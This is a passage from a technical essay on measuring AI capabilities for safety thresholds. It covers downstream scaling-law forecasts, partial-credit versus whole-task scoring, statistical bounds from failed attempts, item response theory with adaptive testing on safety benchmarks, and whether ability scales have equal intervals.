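A score can rise steeply and still be predictable. The logarithm of p^L is L × log p, so if −log p shrinks smoothly as models grow, the negative logarithm of the completion rate does too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a formula of this shape fits twelve popular benchmarks well:

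−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was less than 2 points on two coding tests, where a program either works or does not, and 5.6 points on math word problems. Methods that predict the loss first and then convert it into accuracy had errors about three times as large, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

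This weakens the claim that forecasters need continuous scores. But Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. They also found that predictions become reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task. A developer looking for early warning of a dangerous capability is usually working below that minimum.

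*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids choosing a formula by training a neural network to extrapolate from past scores and losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. Even a perfect forecast of this kind may not apply to the finished model, because later training can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

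### When only complete success does harm

Replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones can mislead when the harm itself is all-or-nothing. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen has no pathogen, so the all-or-nothing score is the valid one, and a partial-credit score of 90% suggests a danger that may not exist yet.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly concede this when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about the gap between countries' AI capabilities. The gap may grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one, and which metric is right depends on how much each measured gain is worth. For a safety framework, the choice would depend on how much harm each gain makes possible.

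The objection seems correct when a developer is deciding whether a model can already carry out a whole attack alone. It is weaker when the model has a human partner. An attacker who can do the tenth step gains a great deal from a model that does the other nine, even though the model would score zero if tested on its own. Attackers can also try again, and a model that completes a task 3% of the time has a 60% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. Some harms also come in degrees. A hacker who steals half of a hospital's records has still done serious damage.

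### Partial credit and its weights

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which all-or-nothing and continuous scores gave different impressions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either ordinary internet resources alone or those resources plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

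On the all-or-nothing score, AI did not help. But the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The results on the 21 steps are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the same people moved through the steps in order and an early lead carries over to later ones. The main result is weak evidence too. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about three quarters. AI may have helped people get started without helping them finish, or it may have helped them finish too, but nine successes are too few to tell. The models were also much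 weaker than those of late 2026.

Partial credit also requires someone to decide what each step is worth. Suppose a task has eight easy steps and two hard ones. One model passes only the easy steps and another passes only the hard ones. If every step earns one point, the first model scores 8 and the second scores 2. If each hard step earns five points instead, the second model scores higher, 10 to 8. Item response models can estimate each step's difficulty from the pattern of results, but difficulty is not the same as value to an attacker. A chemist who can already do the easy steps would want the second model, and a novice might not be able to use either.

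If every step is essential and no help is available, a developer can multiply the success rates of the steps instead of choosing weights. Both models in the example then correctly score zero. Multiplying also makes rare successes easier to estimate. A model that passes each of ten steps half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, and testers would need thousands of full attempts to measure this. With 30 attempts at each step, or 300 in all, they could get an estimate, but a very rough one, because step rates of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make it about six times as high.

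To test a late step by itself, evaluators have to start the model from a prepared state in which all the earlier steps are already done. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) points out that such a test does not check whether success rates from prepared states also hold in real use. It also shows how hidden dependence between steps can mislead evaluators. Suppose a model gets every step right on one attempt in ten and every step wrong on the others. Each of two steps then has a 10% success rate, and multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the model completes both steps 10% of the time.

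Each kind of score has a different weakness, so a developer has good reason to use both. Whole-task success suits METR's hazard indicator, and step scores suit its early warning score. If whole-task success is still zero but the model passes most steps and is improving, the developer can begin preparing safeguards, though the lead time depends on how quickly the model learns to pass the remaining steps.

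### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails every attempt may still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate is q and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − q)^n. This chance is at least 5% for any q up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so testers can reasonably treat that value as the upper limit on the true rate. After 30 attempts with no successes, the limit is 9.5%.

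| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Thirty failures therefore give almost no reassurance against an attacker who can easily try 100 times. Evaluators would need about 30,000 failures to put an upper bound of 1% on that attacker's chance of success, and few could run that many attempts at a long task.

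A small number of attempts can also make progress look like a jump. With 30 attempts at the ten-step task, a model that passes each step 60% of the time has an 83% chance of recording no successes. At 70% the chance is 42%, and at 80% it is 3%. Testers would probably see zeros for several generations of models and then suddenly see a success, even if the models had improved at a constant pace. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues found signs of ability in small models once they added more test questions.

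The risk that remains after a run of failed tests depends on how much progress an attacker loses with each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones, which evaluators test ten times each without success. The evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that an attacker's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the forty failed tests support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, they support it for only 10 attempts.

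The difference is so large because an attacker who loses all progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one who keeps it needs only four in total. When successes are rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if progress is lost, but multiplies it by about 2⁴ = 16 if progress is kept. Most work on a computer is easy to save, so the figure of 10 is probably more accurate for a cyberattack.

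## Item response models: estimating ability and difficulty together

A pass rate depends on the tasks as well as on the model, no matter how many attempts the testers make. Suppose one model passes 88% of an easy test and another passes 50% of a hard one. The second model may be more capable, but we can't tell from the two percentages. The same problem arises when a developer replaces questions that have become too easy with harder ones. Every model's score falls, so a cut score of 50% becomes harder to reach even though nobody has changed it.

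Item response theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century for testing people, separates the effect of a model's ability from that of an item's difficulty. It places the abilities and difficulties of all models and items on one scale, and estimates both from the pattern of passes and failures.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula bears the name of Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician:

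P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability P that a model passes an item depends only on the gap θ − b between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. A model passes half the time if the gap is 0, 73% of the time if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. The gap is the log-odds of passing, measured in logits, so each extra logit multiplies the odds by e (about 2.718).

If every item in the easy test above has a difficulty of −1 and every item in the hard test a difficulty of 2, the first model has an ability of 1 and the second an ability of 2. The formula predicts that the first model would pass 27% of the hard items and the second would pass 95% of the easy ones.

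The Rasch formula assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter formula drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes the item 88% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Low discrimination can be a sign of an ambiguous question or an unreliable grader, either of which can make strong models fail almost as often as weak ones.

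On multiple-choice questions, a model can also pass by guessing. The three-parameter formula adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, the guessing floor c is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then answers correctly about 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%.

"Difficulty" here covers anything that makes models fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which applies the Rasch formula to AI agents, notes that an overly strict grader or an impossible task can raise b, and that the quality of an agent's tools can affect θ. An estimate of θ therefore describes a model together with its tools and instructions.

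### Fitting the formulas to results

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the fitting software starts from arbitrary values and calculates how many items each model should pass. If a model is predicted to pass six items but passes eight, the software raises its estimate of the model's ability. If models pass an item more often than expected, it lowers its estimate of the item's difficulty. It repeats these adjustments until it finds the values that make the observed results most probable.

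This procedure treats the answers as independent, given the model's ability and the items' difficulties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Truong and Koyejo, points out that questions that share a passage or prompt template can violate this assumption. Ten questions about one laboratory protocol provide less evidence than ten questions about different protocols, but the procedure gives both sets the same weight.

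If all models answer the same items, the Rasch estimate of ability depends only on how many items a model passes. A model that passes only the three hardest of five items gets the same θ as one that passes only the three easiest, because its failures on the easy items offset its passes on the hard ones. Under the two-parameter formula, a pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, regardless of its difficulty. So neither formula gives a model extra credit for completing the hard steps of a dangerous task.

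Unusual patterns in the results can also reveal faulty items. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for items whose results were inconsistent with the rest of the test. On the benchmark where this worked best, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid, for example because the answer key was wrong.

When every model attempts every item equally often, the Rasch abilities rank the models exactly as their pass rates do. The Rasch fit also shows how difficult the items are relative to the models' abilities. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the formula to 250 software security tasks, which each AI agent attempted four times. It estimates that 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, which means the agent would fail each of them more than half the time. This shows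 how much room the test has left before it becomes too easy.

### Choosing a zero and a unit, and linking tests

The results determine only the gaps between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. With the two-parameter formula, doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, often by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

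*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks rather than single items, which is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, as the reference benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An ability of 0 on this scale means that a model would score 50% on WinoGrande, not that it has no ability.

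Models don't all need to take the same tests, but the tests must overlap. If two groups of models have taken different tests, and no item or model connects them, their abilities can't be compared. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep enough overlap, they excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

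A developer that analyzes each year's results separately gets a new zero and unit each time. To convert between them, it needs anchors, which are items that appear in both years. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how this works for the Duolingo English Test. The conversion has the form

θ_reference = Aθ + B

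Suppose two anchors have difficulties of 0 and 1 on last year's scale, but −1 and 1 on this year's. The gap between them has doubled, so A is 0.5, and B must also be 0.5 for −1 to become 0. An ability of 3 on this year's scale is then equivalent to 2 on last year's, so if last year's cut score was 2, this year's is 3.

In practice, testers use many anchors and choose the A and B that best match the anchors' pass probabilities overall. A few anchors can drift without doing much harm. Jewsbury and colleagues discarded the worst-fitting anchors, linked four quarters of results, and compared the outcome with a single analysis of all the data. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.998.

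Each of those quarters had hundreds of thousands of test takers, far more than there are AI models. AI anchors may also drift together. If they leak into training data, newer models will pass them more often, and the improvement will appear as greater ability after the conversion. A developer could then conclude that a model has crossed a threshold when it has only memorized the anchors.

### Milestones

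Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended the Rasch formula to tasks that give partial credit for milestones. Each possible score k gets a weight:

weight of k = e^[(θ − b₁) + (θ − b₂) + … + (θ − bₖ)]

A score of 0 has a weight of 1. The probability of each score is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a task has two milestones, with b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, and the model's ability is 0. The weights are 1, e and 1, so the model has a 21% chance of reaching neither milestone, a 58% chance of reaching only the first, and a 21% chance of reaching both. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* also gives each task its own discrimination.

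The value of b₁ is the ability at which scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely. This depends on both steps, and Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that b₁ and b₂ should not be read as the difficulties of the two steps. Suppose a model completes the first step half the time, and completes the second step half the time it gets there. It scores 0 on 50% of attempts and 1 on 25%. If the testers make the second step easier, so that the model completes it 90% of the time it gets there, scores of 1 fall to 5%. The estimate of b₁ then rises by 1.6 logits, as if the first step had become harder, although it has not changed.

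The graded response formula is easier to interpret for this purpose. It applies the two-parameter formula to the probability of reaching at least milestone k, so bₖ is the ability at which a model reaches that milestone half the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it for ratings by AI judges and shows that it becomes the two-parameter formula when there are only two possible scores.

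Judges differ in how strictly they mark, which matters when they decide whether a model has reached a milestone. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version of the Rasch formula that subtracts each judge's severity along with the item's difficulty. Otherwise a model could rank higher just because it had a lenient judge.

### How precisely a test measures ability

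The precision of an ability estimate depends on where the model is on the scale. Under the two-parameter formula, each pass is worth a points, so a test's expected score is the sum of a × P over its items. If ability rises by a small amount, P rises by a × P × (1 − P) times that amount. The expected score therefore rises at the rate

I(θ) = Σ a² P(1 − P)

This sum is the test's information at ability θ. The score also varies by chance. A result that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of P(1 − P), so a result worth a points has a variance of a²P(1 − P). The variance of the whole score is again I(θ), and its standard deviation is √I(θ). An error of one point in the score shifts the ability estimate by about 1/I(θ), so the standard error of the estimate is √I(θ)/I(θ), or

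SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ)

P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5. An item therefore gives the most information about models that pass it about half the time, and very little about models that almost always pass or almost always fail. Higher discrimination increases information only near the item's difficulty. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, but less (0.07 against 0.10) about a model two units away.

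For example, a test might have five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a discrimination of 1. At ability 0, the items provide 0.105, 0.197, 0.25, 0.197 and 0.105 units of information. These add up to 0.853, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√0.853 = 1.08.

| Ability | Expected passes | Chance of passing all five | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
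| 0 | 2.5 | 1% | 0.853 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 30% | 0.614 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 60% | 0.371 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 82% | 0.177 | 2.38 |

The test gives little information about models whose ability exceeds the difficulty of its hardest item. An error of 1.08 logits changes the odds of passing by a factor of 3, and an error of 2.38 logits by a factor of 11. These figures understate the problem, because the formula is an approximation that works badly when a model is likely to pass every item. A perfect score has no finite best-fitting ability, since a higher θ always makes five passes more probable.

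Software usually avoids infinite estimates by using a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* recommends this for models with near-perfect scores, but a prior could hide how capable a dangerous model is. With a common prior (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a model that passes all five items gets an estimated ability of 1.38 and a standard error of 0.76, even if its true ability is 4. If the cut score were 2, no model could cross it on this test. A developer that reports an ability estimate should therefore also say how close the model came to a perfect score.

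To measure a model at ability 4 about as precisely as one at ability 0, the developer could add three items with a difficulty of 4. If it used only items like the old ones, it would need twenty more. But it can't calibrate hard items well until some models pass them, because if every model fails an item, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. A developer that uses such items to set a cut score could set the score too high and get its warning too late.

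When a test has become too easy, a judge may still be able to tell which of two models gave the better answer. A standard formula for such comparisons replaces the item's difficulty in the Rasch formula with the other model's ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has AI judges compare answers, and uses models of known capability to estimate the capability difference that a given preference rate represents. A panel of judges did little better than a single well-chosen judge.

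### Adaptive testing

Evaluators can also use the information formula to shorten a test. In computerized adaptive testing, the software gives the model one item, updates the ability estimate, and picks the remaining item with the largest a²P(1 − P) at the new estimate. With the five items above, the software would start with the item of difficulty 0. It would then give the item of difficulty 1 if the model passed, or the item of difficulty −1 if the model failed.

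*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing items only for their information tends to produce a set of very hard, similar tasks, which makes the full score harder to estimate. It proposes choosing items from several bands of difficulty instead. A developer that only wants to know whether a model is above a cut score could simply pick the items with the most information at the cut.

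### Thousands of items and few models

Human exams often have thousands of test takers, but AI evaluations usually have many more items than models, which makes the estimates unstable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied this problem using answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks.

These benchmarks measure safety behavior, meaning whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look harmful, and tells the truth. On most of them, a "pass" is a refusal. A model with a high θ may therefore be able to help build a weapon but refuse to, or it may lack any knowledge of weapons. The study is good evidence about how well the statistical method works on AI models, but it doesn't measure any dangerous capability.

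Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter formulas, plus a four-parameter one that allows for careless slips. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. The Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, was also better with two parameters than with one on every benchmark. Adding a guessing floor improved this criterion only on HarmBench, and allowing for slips did not improve it on any benchmark.

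The researchers chose the two-parameter formula, but the case for it is less clear than these results suggest. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the Rasch formula scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. They discount this because the fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within every benchmark. That is reasonable, though some of the variation must be noise.

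The noise arises when an item happens to divide a small group of models perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. To measure this, the researchers randomly split the models in half, fitted the formula to each half, and picked the 25 most discriminating items from the first. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

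The researchers regularized the estimates with priors that favor moderate values, which raised the figures substantially, to 68% and 76%. Without this correction, an adaptive test would keep selecting items whose discriminations were overestimated, and its reported precision would be too high.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates on tests that don't involve agents. The two findings are compatible because difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination, and leaving out one model at a time is a less demanding check than splitting the group in half. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook describes a method that gives reliable estimates with as few as two test takers by using pass rates or probabilities instead of single passes and failures.

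### How much shorter a test can be

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tried to reproduce full benchmark scores from a few items, using models they had left out of the calibration. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, they needed about ten adaptively chosen items, 97–99% fewer than the full benchmarks. Ten random items would give the same reduction, so the benefit of adaptive selection was an error 18–34% smaller than with random selection. This advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

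Fixed tests, which give every model the same items, had mixed results too. The researchers built one 25-item test for each of three broad tendencies behind the benchmarks. The test for strictness in refusing had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. The test for recognizing harm in context barely improved on random items, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. It measured how many adaptively chosen items were needed to rank ten new models with a rank correlation of 0.90 to the full benchmark's ranking.

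| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

The saving was 99.9% on AIR-Bench, although random selection matched adaptive testing at about 50 items. On HarmBench, adaptive testing had no advantage over random selection. On SafetyBench it did worse. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing had not reached it with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most where discriminations vary most, but this explains only some of the results. Discriminations varied least on SimpleSafety, where adaptive testing helped, and almost the most on SafetyBench,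 where it didn't.

The θ estimates also separated models whose raw scores were nearly the same. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the logit scale itself, where scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 logits apart before any fitting. On 1,000 items, a score of 99.9% means one failure, so the highest ability estimates depend on very few answers.

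WMDP (Bio) is the closest of the six to a test of dangerous capability, because it asks about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers counted correct answers as unsafe, so a model that knows little biology gets a high "safety ability". A developer could reverse the scale to measure dangerous knowledge, and adaptive testing would still reduce the number of questions by about 94%. But ranking ten models well does not show that a short test can correctly classify each one as above or below a cut score. The developer would also need to know the standard error near the cut.

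Spagliardi and colleagues caution that their difficulty and discrimination estimates depend on the models they tested. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise leaves open, for each test, whether items behave the same way across groups of test takers. The first model to reach a dangerous capability will be stronger than most or all of the models used for calibration. The developer should therefore give it the full set of hard items, even if a short adaptive test sufficed for its predecessors.

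## Whether latent ability scores have equal intervals

Item response models report ability in logits, so a gain from 0 to 1 looks as large as a gain from 3 to 4. If the two gains are different amounts of ability, a claim that progress has doubled, or that a model is halfway to a threshold, depends on the choice of scale. That choice doesn't affect whether a model has reached a cut score.

### The case for equal intervals

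Rasch wanted a comparison of two test takers to come out the same whichever items they took. Under his formula, the odds that a model passes an item are e^(θ − b). The odds of two models on the same item therefore have the ratio

e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

and the item's difficulty cancels out. Suppose the two abilities are 2 and 1. On an item of difficulty 0, the models pass 88% and 73% of the time. On an item of difficulty 4, they pass 12% and 5% of the time. The gap in percentage points is much smaller on the hard item, but the first model's odds are 2.7 times the second's on both.

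Ability cancels out in the same way when we compare two items. If a model passes exactly one of two items with difficulties 0 and 1, it should be the easier one in 73% of cases, whether the model is weak or strong. Rasch called this separation of test takers and items specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo compare it to measuring temperature, where a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer should give the same reading.

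Abilities can't be laid end to end like rods, but in 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that measurement doesn't always require this. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly produce an effect, and it uses only the order of the effects. Here the factors are a model's ability and an item's easiness, and the effect is the pass rate. If replacing model A with model B raises the pass rate exactly as much as replacing a hard item with a medium one, the two steps count as equal, so the step in easiness can serve as a unit for measuring ability.

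The rod has to give consistent results, and a small table of made-up pass rates shows how it can fail.

| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% | 85% |

Model A passes the medium item more often (35%) than model B passes the hard one (30%), so switching from the hard item to the medium one helps more than switching from A to B. B passes the easy item more often (75%) than model C passes the medium one (70%), so switching from the medium item to the easy one helps more than switching from B to C. Switching from the hard item to the easy one should therefore help more than switching from A to C, and A should pass the easy item more often than C passes the hard one. But A passes the easy item 50% of the time, while C passes the hard one 60% of the time.

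This table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation. The order of the three models and of the three items is clear, but no set of abilities and difficulties could produce these pass rates if each rate depended only on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. This holds for any increasing curve relating that difference to the pass rate, so the test does not assume a logistic curve.

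Luce and Tukey's theorem also requires enough models and items that any step on one scale can be matched by a step on the other, and no step may be infinitely larger than another. If all the conditions hold, ability and difficulty both have interval scales with a common unit. Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in 1979 that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of this theory. If the Rasch formula is true, pass probabilities depend only on θ − b and therefore satisfy double cancellation.

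### Testing the premises

Perline and his co-authors assume the Rasch formula, so a developer has to check that it fits the data. Truong and Koyejo describe a test by the statistician Erling Andersen that splits the models into high and low scorers and estimates the items' difficulties separately in each group. If the formula fits, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

AI benchmarks often violate the assumption that all items discriminate equally, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected for all eight benchmarks they tested. When the assumption fails, a one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of passing by more on some items than on others.

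Followers of Rasch respond by discarding the items that don't fit, arguing that they measure something else. Other psychometricians keep the items and add a discrimination parameter. Discarding items can produce a better scale, but the fit of the remaining items is weak evidence for the formula because they were selected to fit it. The developer would have to check the formula again on new data. The developer might also discard the items that matter most. If the hardest steps in making a weapon don't fit with the rest, the remaining items could fit the formula well but measure a less dangerous ability.

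A direct test of double cancellation doesn't assume a logistic curve, but it requires precise pass rates. With 30 attempts per cell in the table above, the 10-point gap between A and C has a standard error of 13 points, so the violation could easily be due to chance. Testing a finite set of models and items also can't show that a match exists for every possible step.

Good fit also doesn't show that there is an ability to measure. Truong and Koyejo explain that, for the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Borsboom and others have proposed network models, in which the things a test measures affect one another directly and have no common cause. For example, an AI model's skill at reading code might help it find bugs without a general "cyber ability" behind both. Researchers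 often can't tell from test results which kind of explanation is correct. If the network explanation is correct, an ability score is only a summary, and there is no underlying amount for its intervals to match.

### How the curve sets the intervals

Most capability scores come from fitting an assumed curve without testing the ordering conditions. The curve, or link function, turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the curve also determines the intervals. For example, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 50% to 73%, at one unit each.

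Suppose four successive models pass 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50% of the tasks in a benchmark. The table compares the three steps from each model to the next, with the first step set to 1.

| Link function | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal (based on the bell curve) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Straight line, clipped at 0% and 100% | 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

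If the models were released at equal time intervals, the rate of progress would be constant on the logistic curve but would more than double after the first step on the straight line. A developer whose threshold was twice the earlier rate could therefore cross it by switching from the logistic curve to the straight line.

Data might settle which curve is right, as they did in chess. Elo ratings originally assumed the normal curve, but weaker players won more often than it predicted, and the logistic curve fit the results better. The difference is largest in the tails. If the two curves have the same slope at 50%, a model four logits below an item's difficulty passes 1.8% of the time on the logistic curve and 0.6% on the normal one. In 100 attempts, that is about two passes versus one or none, so testers would need many more attempts to tell the curves apart.

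The choice of curve for AI benchmarks is still unsettled. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared the logistic curve with a clipped straight line. Lewis reports that the two fitted about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868.

The choice probably matters less for the ECI than for a single benchmark. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so most models score near the middle of at least one, where the curves nearly agree. Lewis accepts that another curve would change small gaps between models but leave the overall picture much the same. As a demonstration, the essay discards the intervals by replacing each model's ECI value with its rank. The ranks and the original values correlate at about 0.97.

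This shows that a graph of the ECI would look similar if it used ranks, but it isn't evidence that either scale has equal intervals. Ranks don't, because a company that released one large upgrade as 100 small ones would raise the top rank by 100 places instead of one. Two scales can also have a correlation of 0.97 and still show different rates of progress. For example, the numbers from 1 to 200 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, but the step from 150 to 151 adds 301 to the square, about three times as much as the step from 50 to 51. Progress that was steady on the original scale would therefore look about three times as fast at 150 as at 50 if it were measured in squares.

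Lewis's stronger objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Mokken scaling drops this assumption and requires only that stronger models be at least as likely to pass each item as weaker ones. The ability scores then only rank the models. If we replace every ability θ with θ³ and redraw each item's curve so that the new value gives the same pass probability as the old one, every prediction stays the same, but of two gaps that were equal, one may now be several times larger than the other.

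Michell points out that a test loses its information about intervals when it becomes free of error. Suppose the items discriminate perfectly, so that every model whose ability is below an item's difficulty fails it and every model above it passes. The results then show only that a model passing ten items is stronger than one passing nine, not by how much. Lewis thinks this may not rule out equal intervals, because a probability of success contains more information than a certain pass or fail. That reply works if the randomness is part of how ability operates, but not if it comes from an unreliable grader. It also needs care with AI models, since developers can set many of them to give the same answer every time. The "probability" of passing then describes variation between items rather than between attempts.

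Some rescalings are still more plausible than others. Lewis concedes that AI capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. People can also sometimes rank differences, for instance by judging that the gap in democracy is larger between the United States and North Korea than between Iceland and the United States. But such judgments are far too imprecise for a threshold that depends on whether progress increased by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1.

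### What odds of success measure

Even pass rates that met every condition of conjoint measurement would leave a choice between two scales. If we write s for e^θ and d for e^b, the Rasch formula becomes

P = s / (s + d)

and the odds of passing are s/d. Three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits are equally spaced on the θ scale, but their strengths s are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Both scales predict exactly the same pass rates.

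Strength has a ratio scale. It has a true zero, since a model with s = 0 never passes any item, and doubling s doubles the odds of passing every item. Moving the zero of the θ scale multiplies every s and every d by the same number, which does not change the ratios between strengths. In games, the same equation is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the opponent's strength in place of d, and Elo ratings are a logarithm of that strength. On a single test, the odds can be calculated directly from the scores. A model that passes 50% of the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, twice the odds of a model that passes a third of them, which are 1 to 2.

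This is a sound measure of how much better one model is at passing those tasks, but it doesn't show that the model has twice the capability behind them. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another on a coding benchmark 99.9% of the time, for odds of about 1,000 to 1, without being 1,000 times better at coding. In another example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The odds that Alice gets the job depend heavily on the employer, even though the workers are the same. In the same way, a more reliable grader could increase the odds ratio between two AI models.

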